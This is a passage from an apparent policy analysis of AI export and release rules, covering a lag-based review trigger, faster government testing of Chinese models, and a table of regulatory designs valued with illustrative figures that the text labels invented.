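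The trigger should use an average lag over at least a year. The release of K3.1 Pro alone would have tripped a three-month trigger based on Raschka's daily figure. Even careful estimates will differ, as AISI's and Barry's estimates of the cyber lag do, so it is safer for the trigger to start a review than to end the rule automatically. The law should also name the tests and the institution in advance, or each side will pick the measurement it likes.

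The government would have to publish results much faster. By June 2026, according to Remler, Commerce had issued only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months late. He recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. He recommends an assessment within 72 hours of each release and a report on China's AI industry twice a year, which could supply the figures for a review. He estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing and CAISI's other work, which is less than six weeks of unnecessary compliance would cost a dozen developers in the example.

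### The designs side by side

The values below are for one capability and use this comparison's invented figures. Each row after the first shows what the design would add to a rule on closed models.

| Design | Assumed effect | Value | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models only | Six months of delay | $2.5 billion | Protection against misuse ends with the lag |
| American open-weight releases too | Nothing while Chinese models lead; two months if an American model would come first | $0 to $0.8 billion | Burdens American developers and may send users to Chinese models |
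| Limits on hosting foreign models | One month for a fifth of attackers | $0.08 billion | Attackers can use foreign hosts or their own copies |
| Controls on distillation | Three more months | $1.25 billion | Gains may fade as Chinese laboratories find substitutes |
| Agreement with China | 18 more months, with a 10% chance of success | $0.75 billion | Nobody can undo a breach |
| Funded adaptation | Later losses fall by another 3% because of the rule | $2.85 billion | Much of the work could happen without the rule |

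These values can't simply be added together. If an agreement with China held for two years, slowing Chinese laboratories by three months would gain nothing for that capability, because the laboratories could not publish it until the agreement ended. Adaptation and a longer lag can reinforce each other, since defenders who have the money to make repairs also need time to finish them.
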